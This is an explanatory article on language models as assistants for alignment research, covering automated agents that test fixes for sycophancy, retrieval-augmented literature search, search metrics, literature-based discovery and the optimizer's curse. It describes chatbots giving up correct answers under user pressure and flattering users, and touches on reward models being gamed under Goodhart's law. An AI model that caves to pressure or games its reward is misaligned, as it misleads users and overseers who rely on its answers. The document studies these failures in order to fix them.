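# AI research assistants for alignment work, from literature search to weakly goal-directed systems

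## Language models as assistants in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Some of it is philosophy or mathematics, much of it consists of ordinary machine-learning experiments, and the results are spread across preprints, company reports and forum posts. Since at least 2022, researchers have tried to use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work. An AI research assistant is any system that does part of a researcher's work, from a program that answers one question about the literature to a system that works alone for two days and produces a trained model.

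### An example: models that cave

Chatbots often give up a correct answer when the user pushes back, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. For example, a model that has just named Canberra as the capital of Australia may apologise and agree when the user insists it is Sydney. The challenge for developers is to train a model to keep to a correct answer under pressure without making it worse at everything else.

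An assistant can take over much of the reading that a human researcher would do at the start of a project. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to four "librarian" agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One looked for general safety training methods, and another for methods aimed at sycophancy. A third covered the causes of sycophancy and the pitfalls in measuring it, and the fourth covered recent work in neighbouring areas. For each method, the librarians added an entry to a shared survey with the main idea, when the method should help, and instructions detailed enough to repeat it.

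Later in the same project, an agent working on sycophancy added an entry on a different problem, how to train a network on a new task without erasing what it already knows. Recent papers had found that a model forgets less if it trains on its own answers, with a teacher that stays close to the original model. The agent noted that sycophancy fixes have a similar problem, since a change that stops a small model from giving in to users can also reduce its general ability. The remedy for forgetting might therefore work there too. Connections like this, where a result in one body of work could answer a question in another, are the kind that matter for research assistants.

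The agent's entry included a training recipe that uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The researcher writes pairs of prompts, one with the user's pressure and one without, and adds some pairs with no pressure on either side. The model in training (the student) answers the pressured prompt, and training then moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's on the plain prompt. It does this by minimising the sum over all words of *q*(*w*) log(*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*)), where *q*(*w*) is the student's probability for the word *w* and *p*(*w*) is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two agree. The suggested link remains a guess until somebody tests it, which would mean training several versions with different shares of no-pressure pairs and checking whether a larger share protects general ability while the model still resists pressure.

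Chen and colleagues put every method their agents proposed through the same steps. The agent writes a short paper on the method before any results exist, so that it cannot fit its explanation to the outcome. Another model reads the code and rejects it if it uses test questions or copies answers from a stronger system. Training then runs for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the trained model on sycophancy and general ability. In the sycophancy run, the agents proposed 221 methods. The best closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on the tests the agents were working against. This was the smallest gain among the ten failures in the study.

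### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes how developers generally set the weights: they express a goal as a mathematical function, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better on it. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, that function rewards the model for giving high probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of text.

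Pretraining makes a model good at producing plausible text, which both helps and hurts in research. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, reports in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that when he asked Claude or GPT-4 for references on a niche topic, the models usually made them up, and he often could not tell whether a reference was real until he searched for it. He suggests thinking of a language model as a "really good prior distribution over what humans might say". On that view, a model should be roughly expected to invent a reference when it lacks the specific fact. A common remedy is retrieval, in which a program fetches real passages and adds them to the model's input.

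A pretrained model also has no particular preference for being "helpful", as *alignment and control* (2025) puts it. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers change this mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a program that checks whether code runs, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains against that "learned reward model", as EleutherAI's *Alignment* calls it.

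RLHF is also one suspected cause of sycophancy. If people like answers that agree with them, training on their preferences rewards agreement. An agent in the study by Chen and colleagues gave this reason for one proposed method, which trains the model to prefer answers that maintain its position over answers that give in.

To let a model run experiments, engineers put it in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and a description of the available commands, then writes a command. An ordinary program carries out the command, such as a web search or a training run, and adds the result to the text the model uses to write its next command. This arrangement, in which a language model chooses each action based on earlier results, is called an agent. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* gives AutoGPT, an early agent, as the best-known example. A more recent example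 comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), access to a shared forum, and storage for its files.

The model's weights do not normally change during such a run, so information carries over from one step to the next as text, which accumulates. Chen and colleagues therefore start a fresh session for every new method and let the agent keep a memory file of what it has tried and the resulting scores.

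### Conceptual and empirical research

Sycophancy suits this treatment because a test can show whether a fix worked, but much of alignment research has no such test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considers automating alignment research an especially important use of AI for safety, distinguishes work that people can check by experiment or formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research.

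*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is a conceptual paper on whether researchers can measure how far a system pursues goals. One approach infers a goal from the system's behavior, but the answer depends on the assumptions in the researcher's formal theory of goals and agents. Another looks for goals inside the network, where the result depends on how the researcher interprets the internal states. Both approaches also assume that researchers can list the possible goals in advance. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Readers judge that conclusion by working through the reasoning, and two competent readers may disagree.

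One empirical example is an idea that a human participant submitted to Chen and colleagues. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, states a fact correctly when the question is neutral but contradicts it under pressure. The model may lack the knowledge, or the pressure may keep that knowledge out of its answer. The participant cited an experiment by Irpan and colleagues (2025), who copied the network's internal activity on the neutral prompt into its processing of the pressured one. Resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%, which favours the second explanation. Anyone with the model and a graphics processor can repeat the measurement.

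Demski, who works in mathematical philosophy, found the models useful for programming in 2024 but close to useless for the work he cared about. They agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarized his own points back to him. This is his general impression rather than the result of a systematic experiment, and it mostly concerns versions of Claude older than Claude 3. Still, it shows why sycophancy matters in a research assistant, since an assistant that gives in to its user is a poor critic of the user's ideas.

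### Where the idea came from

In March 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that mainly helps junior researchers into the field, announced in *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* that it would build language-model tools for alignment researchers. Logan Riggs Smith, Jacques Thibodeau and Jan Hendrik Kirchner were among those involved, and the work became known as "accelerating alignment". The team first planned one tool to summarise existing research or expand an outline into a draft, and another to generate counterexamples and counterarguments. It also collected a dataset of alignment texts and intended to fine-tune GPT models on it.

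Thibodeau's *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* (December 2022) covers 22 respondents, too few to say much about the field as a whole. They spent most of their time reading, discussing, writing and brainstorming. Talking to colleagues and getting feedback took little of that time, but many rated it among the most valuable things they did, and many liked the idea of an AI version of a favourite researcher who would comment on drafts. The team used "accelerating alignment" to mean both helping researchers and having AI generate the research, the two halves of the later debate. It wanted its tools ready before much stronger models arrived, so that alignment work could benefit from those models in their first months. It also worried that the same tools would speed up work on making AI more capable, so it kept most of its methods private.

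The ambitions grew, and the notice for a later talk by Jacques Thibodeau gave his goal as raising alignment researchers' productivity by 10 to 100 times "during crunch time". The original project has since ended. Kirchner went to Anthropic and co-wrote the sycophancy study described above, while Mehta and Thibodeau founded Coordinal Research, a start-up for automating safety research. Thibodeau left in October 2025, and the start-up wound down in 2026.

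OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this system on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Building the first automated researcher would itself take alignment work, which the plan split into three parts. The team would develop a training method that still works on tasks people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its techniques caught them.

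OpenAI ended this programme too when it dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike moved to Anthropic and, according to Thibodeau's *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research*, still considers automated alignment the best bet for the medium term. The 2026 experiments with agents that propose and test alignment methods have much the same aim.

Some sympathetic researchers disliked the aim from the start. Demski calls AI help with safety research a priority, but he objects to "automated alignment researcher" as the end goal. He argues that people whose main approach to alignment is to use AI to accelerate alignment can easily lose track of what the AI was supposed to accelerate. He would rather pair engineers with safety researchers who have their own approach and can tell the engineers whether the tools help. In a discussion of Leike's essay *A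 minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter put getting good alignment research out of early AI systems roughly on a par with doing the research oneself, but acknowledged that delegation could fail in many ways.

### The staged proposal

One answer to such worries is to proceed in stages. At first, the language model only searches the literature and points out connections, and people do everything else. Later, once people have judged it safe, they give a system a research question to pursue as its own goal, with fixed limits on time, resources and permitted methods. Goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and such a system is weakly goal-directed. The proposal rests on four premises.

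1. The alignment literature holds useful connections that people miss. One respondent to the 2022 survey wanted a way to discover whether another researcher had already worked out the same idea under "different names for everything".

2. A language model can find these connections at little added risk. Demski makes a cautious version of this point about models already in wide use: the world is running whatever risk they carry anyway, though he adds that this does not make every use of them harmless.

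3. Help beyond that requires a system that pursues goals. Finding a passage takes a single request, whereas a research project runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, and on this premise something has to choose its next action with the intended result in view.

4. People can tell when such a system is safe to run, that is, they can show on stated evidence that the risk of serious harm stays below a stated level, for a given task and a given degree of access. Whether its research is right is a separate matter. An agent confined to one graphics processor may endanger nobody and still report a fix for sycophancy that does not work.

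Someone can accept that language models find useful connections safely and with few resources, and still refuse to give any system a goal. The case for giving a system a goal depends on the third and fourth premises.

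## Searching and reading the alignment literature

Even an assistant that only searches and reads needs access to the literature, and alignment research has never been collected in one place. Some of it appears in conference papers or on the preprint server arXiv. Much of the rest appears as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, where the best objection to a post may be in a comment. AI companies publish some results only on their own websites. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) write in *Researching Alignment Research* that researchers use several channels because they want to exchange ideas quickly, and that newcomers then struggle to get an overview.

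Inconsistent terminology makes searching harder still. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a field with several ways of dividing up its problems and several conventions for naming them. A keyword search for "sycophancy" misses a post about chatbots that give in when users disagree, unless the post uses the technical term. A search for "alignment" can also return papers unrelated to AI safety, because in language technology the word has an older meaning, matching the words in a sentence with those in its translation.

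Theorists and experimenters also tend to publish in different places. Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and grouped the articles whose numbers were similar. They labelled the five resulting groups agent alignment, tool alignment (largely about language models), foundations, governance and value alignment. Work on foundations appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, and its numbers were far from those of the applied work on agents and tools. Some of that distance may come from formatting, since a forum post and a paper would get different numbers even if they covered the same subject. People who work on related problems but publish on different sites can easily miss each other's work.

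### What researchers wanted in 2022

In 2022, the AI Safety Camp team surveyed 22 researchers about where they published, how they spent their time, where their ideas came from, which software they used and what slowed them down. The team then described several AI tools and asked respondents to assume that the tools worked, even if GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, was not capable enough.

About half of the respondents shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. Their working days varied widely. One estimated that reading took 10% of their time and another said 20%, while a third spent 70–75% of the time on interpretability projects writing and debugging code. Many felt there were too many papers and posts to read and thought summaries would be useful. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments written by GPT. One respondent called the amount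 of research and discussion a bottleneck and wanted relevant material to turn up at the right moment.

Some respondents described problems other than searching the literature. One skipped most forum posts because they did not address the core of alignment, and suspected that the real difficulty was understanding half-formed ideas from a few people who know what they are doing. Better search would not help this person much. Another had so many notes that the relevant ones were hard to find, and kept some on paper for security, where no program could search them.

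Thibodeau used GPT-3 to extract the key points from researchers' open-ended answers about what they wanted from language models.

### The Alignment Research Dataset and Stampy

The same team released version 1.0 of the Alignment Research Dataset on 4 June 2022. It put papers, forum posts, blogs, books and transcripts of recordings into one format. According to that version's documentation, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the record for an arXiv paper contains its title, authors, date, full text and bibliography. It also contains a citation level, which is 0 for a paper on the team's own list, 1 for a paper that a level-0 paper cites, and 2 for a paper that a level-1 paper cites.

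The team built its list by hand from an existing bibliography and its own judgement. To find papers it had missed, it trained a simple classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite. The classifier gave each paper in arXiv's AI section a score between 0 and 1, and the team added those above 0.75. Raising the cutoff would have excluded more irrelevant papers but also more relevant ones.

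Volunteers at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, later took over the collection. Their description of it, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents, including readings from an introductory course, selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, YouTube transcripts, and the blogs of several companies and individual researchers. The file sizes in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* roughly show how much comes from each source. The arXiv file takes up 117 of about 440 megabytes, while the Alignment Forum and LessWrong files together take up 137. A search engine that covers only academic papers would therefore miss much of what the volunteers collected. The volunteers warn that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk, and advise care in training a model on them. The same imbalance could affect an assistant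 that searches the collection without being trained on it, for instance when someone asks what researchers in general think about those risks.

Jacques Thibodeau, who helped build the collection, reported about two years later that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used it and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had used it for evaluations. In 2026 a maintainer acknowledged that the public copy was out of date and that the program that gathers the texts still did not collect comments.

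The best-known tool built on the collection is Stampy, the chatbot on AISafety.info. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy first looks for an answer that a person has already written for the site. If there is none, it searches the collection for relevant passages, and a language model summarizes them with links to the sources. The volunteers tell users that Stampy sometimes makes things up and that they can check the links when in doubt. Stampy also can't retrieve papers that nobody has added to the collection, so it depends on the collection being kept up to date.

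Some researchers have mapped the field. One review of technical AI safety covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts the work into research agendas. Its *Methodology* loosely defines an agenda as a set of papers with similar methods, similar aims or something in common among the people who lead it. The same paper or person can appear under several agendas. A map like this helps readers who don't know the right search term, because it groups related work, but it takes a lot of work to make and starts to go out of date as soon as its coverage ends.

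### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Engineers call Stampy's method retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a researcher asks how to stop a model from giving up correct answers when users push back.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every document into short passages, often of a fixed length, because a whole paper covers too many subjects to compare with one question. A split can leave a result in one passage and its main caveat in the next.

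Another neural network, called an embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A post about chatbots that give in when users disagree can therefore have a vector close to that of a paper on sycophancy, even if the two share no keywords.

When the question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector *q*. The program compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage by cosine similarity:

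cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions affect the result. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Let the question be *q* = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

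| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity | Re-ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a paper's recipe for training a model to hold its position | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | 0.9 |
| B: a forum post complaining that chatbots cave | (2, 3, 6) | 19/21 ≈ 0.90 | 0.4 |
| C: a study of the tone that users prefer | (1, −2, 2) | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 | dropped |

For passage A, the numerator is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9. The program keeps the two closest passages, A and B, and drops C. Passage B scores slightly higher than A because its wording is so close to the question, although it offers no remedy.

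Many systems therefore add a re-ranking step, in which a slower model reads the question together with each shortlisted passage and scores how well the passage answers it. Running this model on the whole collection would take too long, but here it reads only two passages and ranks A first. The program then labels the passages, copies them into the language model's input, and instructs the model to cite the passage's label after every claim it takes from one. Finally, the program replaces the labels with links.

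If the program accepts only labels that it supplied, each link leads to a document in the collection. The language model may still misread a passage, or attach the passage's label to a sentence that came from its training.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually judge a search by two numbers. Recall is the share of the relevant works that the search found, and precision is the share of the results that are relevant. *SPAR* (2025), which tests a paper-search agent, writes them as follows:

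Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of relevant works a search returns, FN (false negatives) the number of relevant works it misses, and FP (false positives) the number of irrelevant works it returns. Suppose 40 relevant works exist and a search returns 50 works, 30 of them relevant. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is 30/40 = 0.75, and precision, TP / (TP + FP), is 30/50 = 0.6. The researcher looks through 20 irrelevant works and misses 10 relevant ones. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is a common way to combine the two measures, and is about 0.67 here.

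The purpose of the search determines which number matters more. Somebody who wants three good introductions to sycophancy can tolerate low recall, but somebody checking whether an idea is new can't, because a single missed paper may already contain it.

Precision is fairly easy to measure because people can read the search results. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) surveys alignment work in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. Its search required at least two keywords, a threshold chosen after checking a sample of 100 articles as the best balance between relevance and the number of results. Annotators then read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers and judged that 497 focused on alignment, a precision of 0.63. These numbers don't measure recall, because the annotators never saw relevant papers that contained only one of the keywords.

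Measuring a search's recall requires knowing which relevant papers it missed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of work on value alignment, gathered 128 papers through search and screening. It then inspected 75 more from those papers' bibliographies and included 44 of them. If all of the included papers count as relevant, the original search found at most about three quarters of the relevant papers. The true figure is probably lower because, to keep the project manageable, the review did not check the bibliographies of the 44 added papers.

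### Search agents

Ordinary retrieval sends one query and uses the results. A search agent can read the first results, change its query and try again. If asked about sycophancy, it might notice that some papers use the words "deference" or "caving" instead, search for those, and then look up the papers that the best results cite.

*Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called LITERAS that divides literature search among four agents. A planner writes search strings for PubMed, a large database of medical papers. A second agent runs the searches and removes duplicates. A validation agent filters and ranks the articles by relevance, date, method and quality, and a critic orders another round if too few pass. An agent for alignment research would also have to follow links and comment threads, because many forum posts have no formal bibliography.

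*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger tests of literature search. It drew on more than 1,000 computer science topics and organised the searches around four reasons a researcher might have for searching. The systems searched a collection on the scale of a million papers, with tools for running queries and following citations. Agents did better than systems that searched only once, but the best system found only 31.2% of the target papers within its first 100 results and 35.2% in everything it returned.

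The small gap between those two figures suggests that the system's main problem was finding papers rather than ranking them. Perfect ranking of its results could have added at most four percentage points to the first figure, since most of the missing papers never appeared in the results. When Pan and colleagues compared language models inside the same search program, the models that used more text for planning did not consistently find more papers.

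Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *SPAR* compares its agent with Google, Google with a query rewritten by GPT-4o, Google Scholar, and PaSa, an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning. Each system searched its own source, so a high score could reflect a better database as much as better searching. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare language models, because they give every model the same collection and tools.

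The choice of baseline also matters, because a language model that lists papers from memory is easy to beat. *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval* (2026) compares the PaSaMaster system with models such as GPT and Gemini that can search and open pages and are prompted to verify each source before returning it. It also tests PaSaMaster against Google Scholar for keyword search, OpenScholar for search by meaning, and Google Scholar Labs as an agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps. It measures cost as well as accuracy, which is sensible for a tool that researchers would use every day.

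All recall scores depend on an answer key, usually the reference list of a published paper. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) supports the use of "deep research" systems, which search and read over many rounds, but rejects human citation lists as a ground truth. Authors overlook relevant papers, and a search system that finds one of them gets no credit for recall and loses precision. Some of the misses and false alarms in published results are therefore probably errors in the key. That makes scores of 31% and 35% hard to take at face value, though the key would have to be missing a lot of papers for the true scores to be good.

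These tests also concern academic papers. An alignment assistant has far fewer than a million documents to search, but a larger share of them are outside the scholarly databases and use informal names. The benchmarks do not show whether these differences make the search easier or harder overall.

### Errors in citations and summaries

The chatbot fault most familiar to users is inventing references. Models do this most easily when they write citations from memory, as happened to Demski with niche topics. A program can catch most invented references by looking up the title, authors and year in a database. In the test of PaSaMaster, which works this way, the hallucination rate is the share of returned papers that match no real scholarly record or have provably wrong source details. In alignment research, this rule would count a genuine forum post as invented, because scholarly databases do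 not usually list forum posts. The checker also needs an index of the forums and company websites.

An assistant may cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support. For example, it might cite the experiment by Irpan and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B as evidence that the method they tested cures sycophancy in language models, but the result concerns one small model, which was still sycophantic some of the time. A program can check whether a quotation or number appears in the source, but checking whether the source supports the claim requires understanding what both mean. A second language model can flag doubtful cases, though it can make the same mistake as the first.

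Missed works are worse in one respect, because nothing in the answer points to them. An early version of the Alignment Research Dataset had this problem. The first count showed alignment publications on arXiv falling in recent years, which raised the suspicion that the collection lacked recent papers. After a classifier found more of them, the count showed a steep rise instead. A maintainer can test for such gaps mechanically, but only with a list of works that the search ought to find. If an expert names 20 papers on sycophancy and the assistant returns 12 of them, its recall on that list is 0.6. The test does not measure whether the assistant finds papers that the expert doesn't know.

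The same episode shows how an accurate summary can mislead. If the team had published its first graph without the correction, an assistant could have reported the decline faithfully, with a correct citation and a supporting passage, and the reader would have learned something false. The citation would have passed every mechanical check. Catching an error in the source itself requires examining its data and reasoning, repeating the work, or finding a later correction. Retrieval can help find a correction if the collection contains it and the search returns it with the original.

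### What the reading role requires

The first need is a collection that covers forum posts, comments and company websites as well as papers, and records the date and version of each document. It should also list alternative names for the same idea. This isn't technically difficult, but someone has to maintain the collection, and the Alignment Research Dataset shows what can happen when only a few volunteers do it. Some gaps will remain. Kirchner and colleagues point out that researchers may leave important topics undocumented because they consider the information dangerous.

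The assistant needs the full text of these documents, because an abstract often leaves out the conditions under which a result holds. It also needs permission to send search queries, but not to run experiments, publish anything or change files. Queries to an outside search engine reveal what a researcher is working on, so a team that keeps its methods private, as the AI Safety Camp team did, can search a local copy of the documents instead.

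A sensible way to handle citations is to have the assistant quote the exact passage behind each claim, and have a separate program confirm that the document exists and contains those words. The researcher can then spend their reading time on the few passages that an argument depends on. These checks don't reveal works the assistant missed, so anyone who wants to claim that an idea is new should also search for it under other names and ask a colleague.

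A researcher's reading time ultimately limits how much of the literature they can use. At two minutes each, the 790 titles and abstracts in the ACL survey would take one person about 26 hours. Thibodeau observes that papers take a long time to read and are often not worth the effort, so researchers may read too many or almost none. He wanted an assistant that would go through new and old papers unprompted and pass on the parts that matter to a particular person's project. He also recognized that too many suggestions would break the researcher's concentration. Ten suggestions a day at five minutes each would take 50 minutes before the assistant had saved any time. Suggested new links between works would take even longer to check, because no passage in either work states the link.

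## Finding connections between separate works

A connection is a relation between two works that neither states. Two papers may use the same mathematics under different names, or contradict each other without either author noticing. One may also answer a question raised in the other. For example, a remedy for forgetting described in one paper might help with the sycophancy studied in another.

Works on the same topic need not be connected. A search may return two papers that measure sycophancy in different chatbots, but a researcher may learn nothing more from comparing them than from reading each alone. Connected works can use such different vocabulary that their embeddings are far apart. Citations are of limited help because they record links that some author has already made.

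An analogy is closer to a connection. Someone might compare a sycophantic chatbot to a courtier who flatters a king, and the comparison may prompt an idea, but nothing definite follows from it. An analogy becomes a connection when specific parts of one work correspond to specific parts of the other, and a claim that could turn out to be false carries over between them.

### Swanson and fish oil

In 1986, Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis he had found by comparing other people's papers. His method, literature-based discovery, needs two groups of papers whose authors don't know each other's work. If one group links A to B, the other links B to C, and no paper links A to C, a researcher can hypothesize that A affects C.

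Swanson's C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow sharply in the cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he worked through the titles of two literatures by hand. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have unusually thick blood, and their platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) clumped together easily. Fish oil contains EPA, a fatty acid that reduces both. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients.

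*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* summarises an early version of the procedure. The researcher searches MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, for titles about C and then for titles about A, and lists the terms the two sets share as candidates for B. Swanson called what such a search can find "undiscovered public knowledge", because every piece is already in print.

The conclusion does not follow by logic alone and had to be tested. Thick blood might be a minor factor in Raynaud's, or a result of it, in which case thinning the blood would do little.

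*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial by researchers at Albany Medical College. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then exposed them to cold and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

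In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson cited an early report of this trial as support for his method. The trial reasonably supports the hypothesis, at least for primary Raynaud's, though the comparison of attacks rests on 20 patients. Its support for the method is weaker because the abstract reports blood pressure and the timing of attacks but no measurements of blood thickness or platelets, so it doesn't show whether fish oil worked through the links Swanson had found. One success also doesn't show how many such hypotheses fail.

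Swanson found other links, including one between magnesium and migraine. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, cites evidence that his ideas were popular with information scientists but little used by biomedical researchers. It also notes that very few studies had looked at scientists using such tools.

One difficulty is the number of candidates, since a common middle term links almost everything. In alignment, the word "reward" would link thousands of texts with no useful connection. The AISafety.info collection of 14,271 documents contains about 102 million pairs. A language model can narrow these down by comparing the documents' claims, whereas Swanson had only the words in their titles.

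### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

An example from alignment shows what this comparison involves. The example is reconstructed in hindsight, because writers on alignment made the link long ago without such a system.

The first text comes from decision analysis, which helps people choose by estimating the value of each option. Smith and Winkler (2006) point out in *The Optimizer's Curse* that these estimates contain errors. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably highest partly because its error was positive, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed. *Optimizer's curse*, a short reference entry, quotes their example of three options that are all truly worth zero, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, it would be about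 2.5.

Smith and Winkler later found a mistake in one of their simulations. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces the numbers, but the expected disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. An assistant that read only the original paper would pass on the wrong numbers.

The second text is any discussion of Goodhart's law in alignment. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the learned reward model, which may give high scores to answers that people would not want.

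To propose the link, a system would have to extract the following from each text.

| | Decision analysis | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Alternatives open to the decision maker | Answers or behaviours the model could produce |
| What people care about | True value | What people actually want |
| What they can measure | Estimated value | Reward |
| How they choose | Take the highest estimate | Train towards the highest reward |
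| What goes wrong | The choice disappoints | The behaviour is worse than its reward suggests |
| Remedy | Adjust the estimates before choosing | Left open |

The two columns share hardly any technical vocabulary, but they do share the structure *U* = *V* + *X*, where *U* is the measurement, *V* is the true value and *X* is an error. Choosing the largest *U* tends to select a large *X* as well as a large *V*. The link is worth proposing because, as the last row shows, one text has a remedy for a problem that the other leaves open.

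The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what is known about the options in general. If true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best guess at the true value behind a measurement *u* is

μ + (*u* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose an agent tests 100 fixes for sycophancy. Their true gains average 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, the test's error has a standard deviation of 4, and the top fix scores 22. True differences between the fixes account for 9/25 = 0.36 of the variance in scores, so the researcher should expect the top fix to have a true gain of 10 + 12 × 0.36 ≈ 14.3 points. Reporting 22 would overstate the gain by about half.

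A good proposal would include the limits of the correspondence. The errors in this model are random, whereas Goodhart's law also covers people and systems that respond to the measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference page on LessWrong, mentions that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code. Programmers paid this way can write longer programs to earn more, and correcting for random error won't prevent that.

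The remedy also depends on knowing how large the errors are. The same page gives an example of five options worth $10 each, with errors of about $2, and five worth −$20 each, with errors of about $100. The highest estimate among the good options averages about $12 and the highest among the bad ones about $96, so the decision maker will probably pick a bad option. An accurate correction would prevent this, but if the assumed error is too small for even a few options, a wide search is likely to find them. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, another copy of the text, adds a caveat from the researcher Scott Garrabrant that if the measurement and the true value are correlated and normally distributed, the option with the highest measurement is still the best choice, although it won't be as good as it looks.

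### Three tests of a connection

A proposed connection is true if the parts correspond and the conclusion follows under conditions that someone can state. It is new if nobody has published it, and useful if it would change what a researcher does next. Swanson's hypothesis did well on all three criteria, apart from the reservation about secondary Raynaud's.

The link between the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law is a harder case. It is true where the errors are random, and it is useful because it gives anyone who tests many fixes a reason to retest the winner on fresh questions before reporting its score. But it isn't new, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, already coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this combination.

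A system that searched only scholarly databases could easily miss that, because the term appears on a reference page and not in a journal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has already published a link, and that a search would find it 35% of the time if so, roughly the recall of the best system tested by Pan and colleagues. If the search finds nothing, there is still about a 39% chance (0.325/0.825) that the link is already in print.

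People miss prior work too. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls co-writing "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which came out a year after Smith and Winkler's paper and was cited three times in 20 years. The two papers overlap a good deal, and both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Gelman wrote about the overlap after somebody sent him an introduction to the optimizer's curse.

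How much novelty matters depends on the user. A researcher who has never heard of Goodhart's curse benefits from learning about it, as long as the assistant presents it as existing work and gives the source. Someone about to spend six months writing it up needs to know that the idea is not new.

### Whether models propose good ideas

Most of the evidence on this concerns research ideas in general, many of which combine earlier work. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran a comparison with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) report in *Priced Guidance* that proposals from language models could get higher ratings for novelty than proposals from people, but that the models' ideas lacked variety and the models were unreliable judges of their own work. In a 2025 follow-up, Si, Yang and Hashimoto studied what happened when researchers carried the ideas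 out, and found a gap between how good the models' ideas looked on paper and how well they turned out. Even expert ratings of an idea are therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

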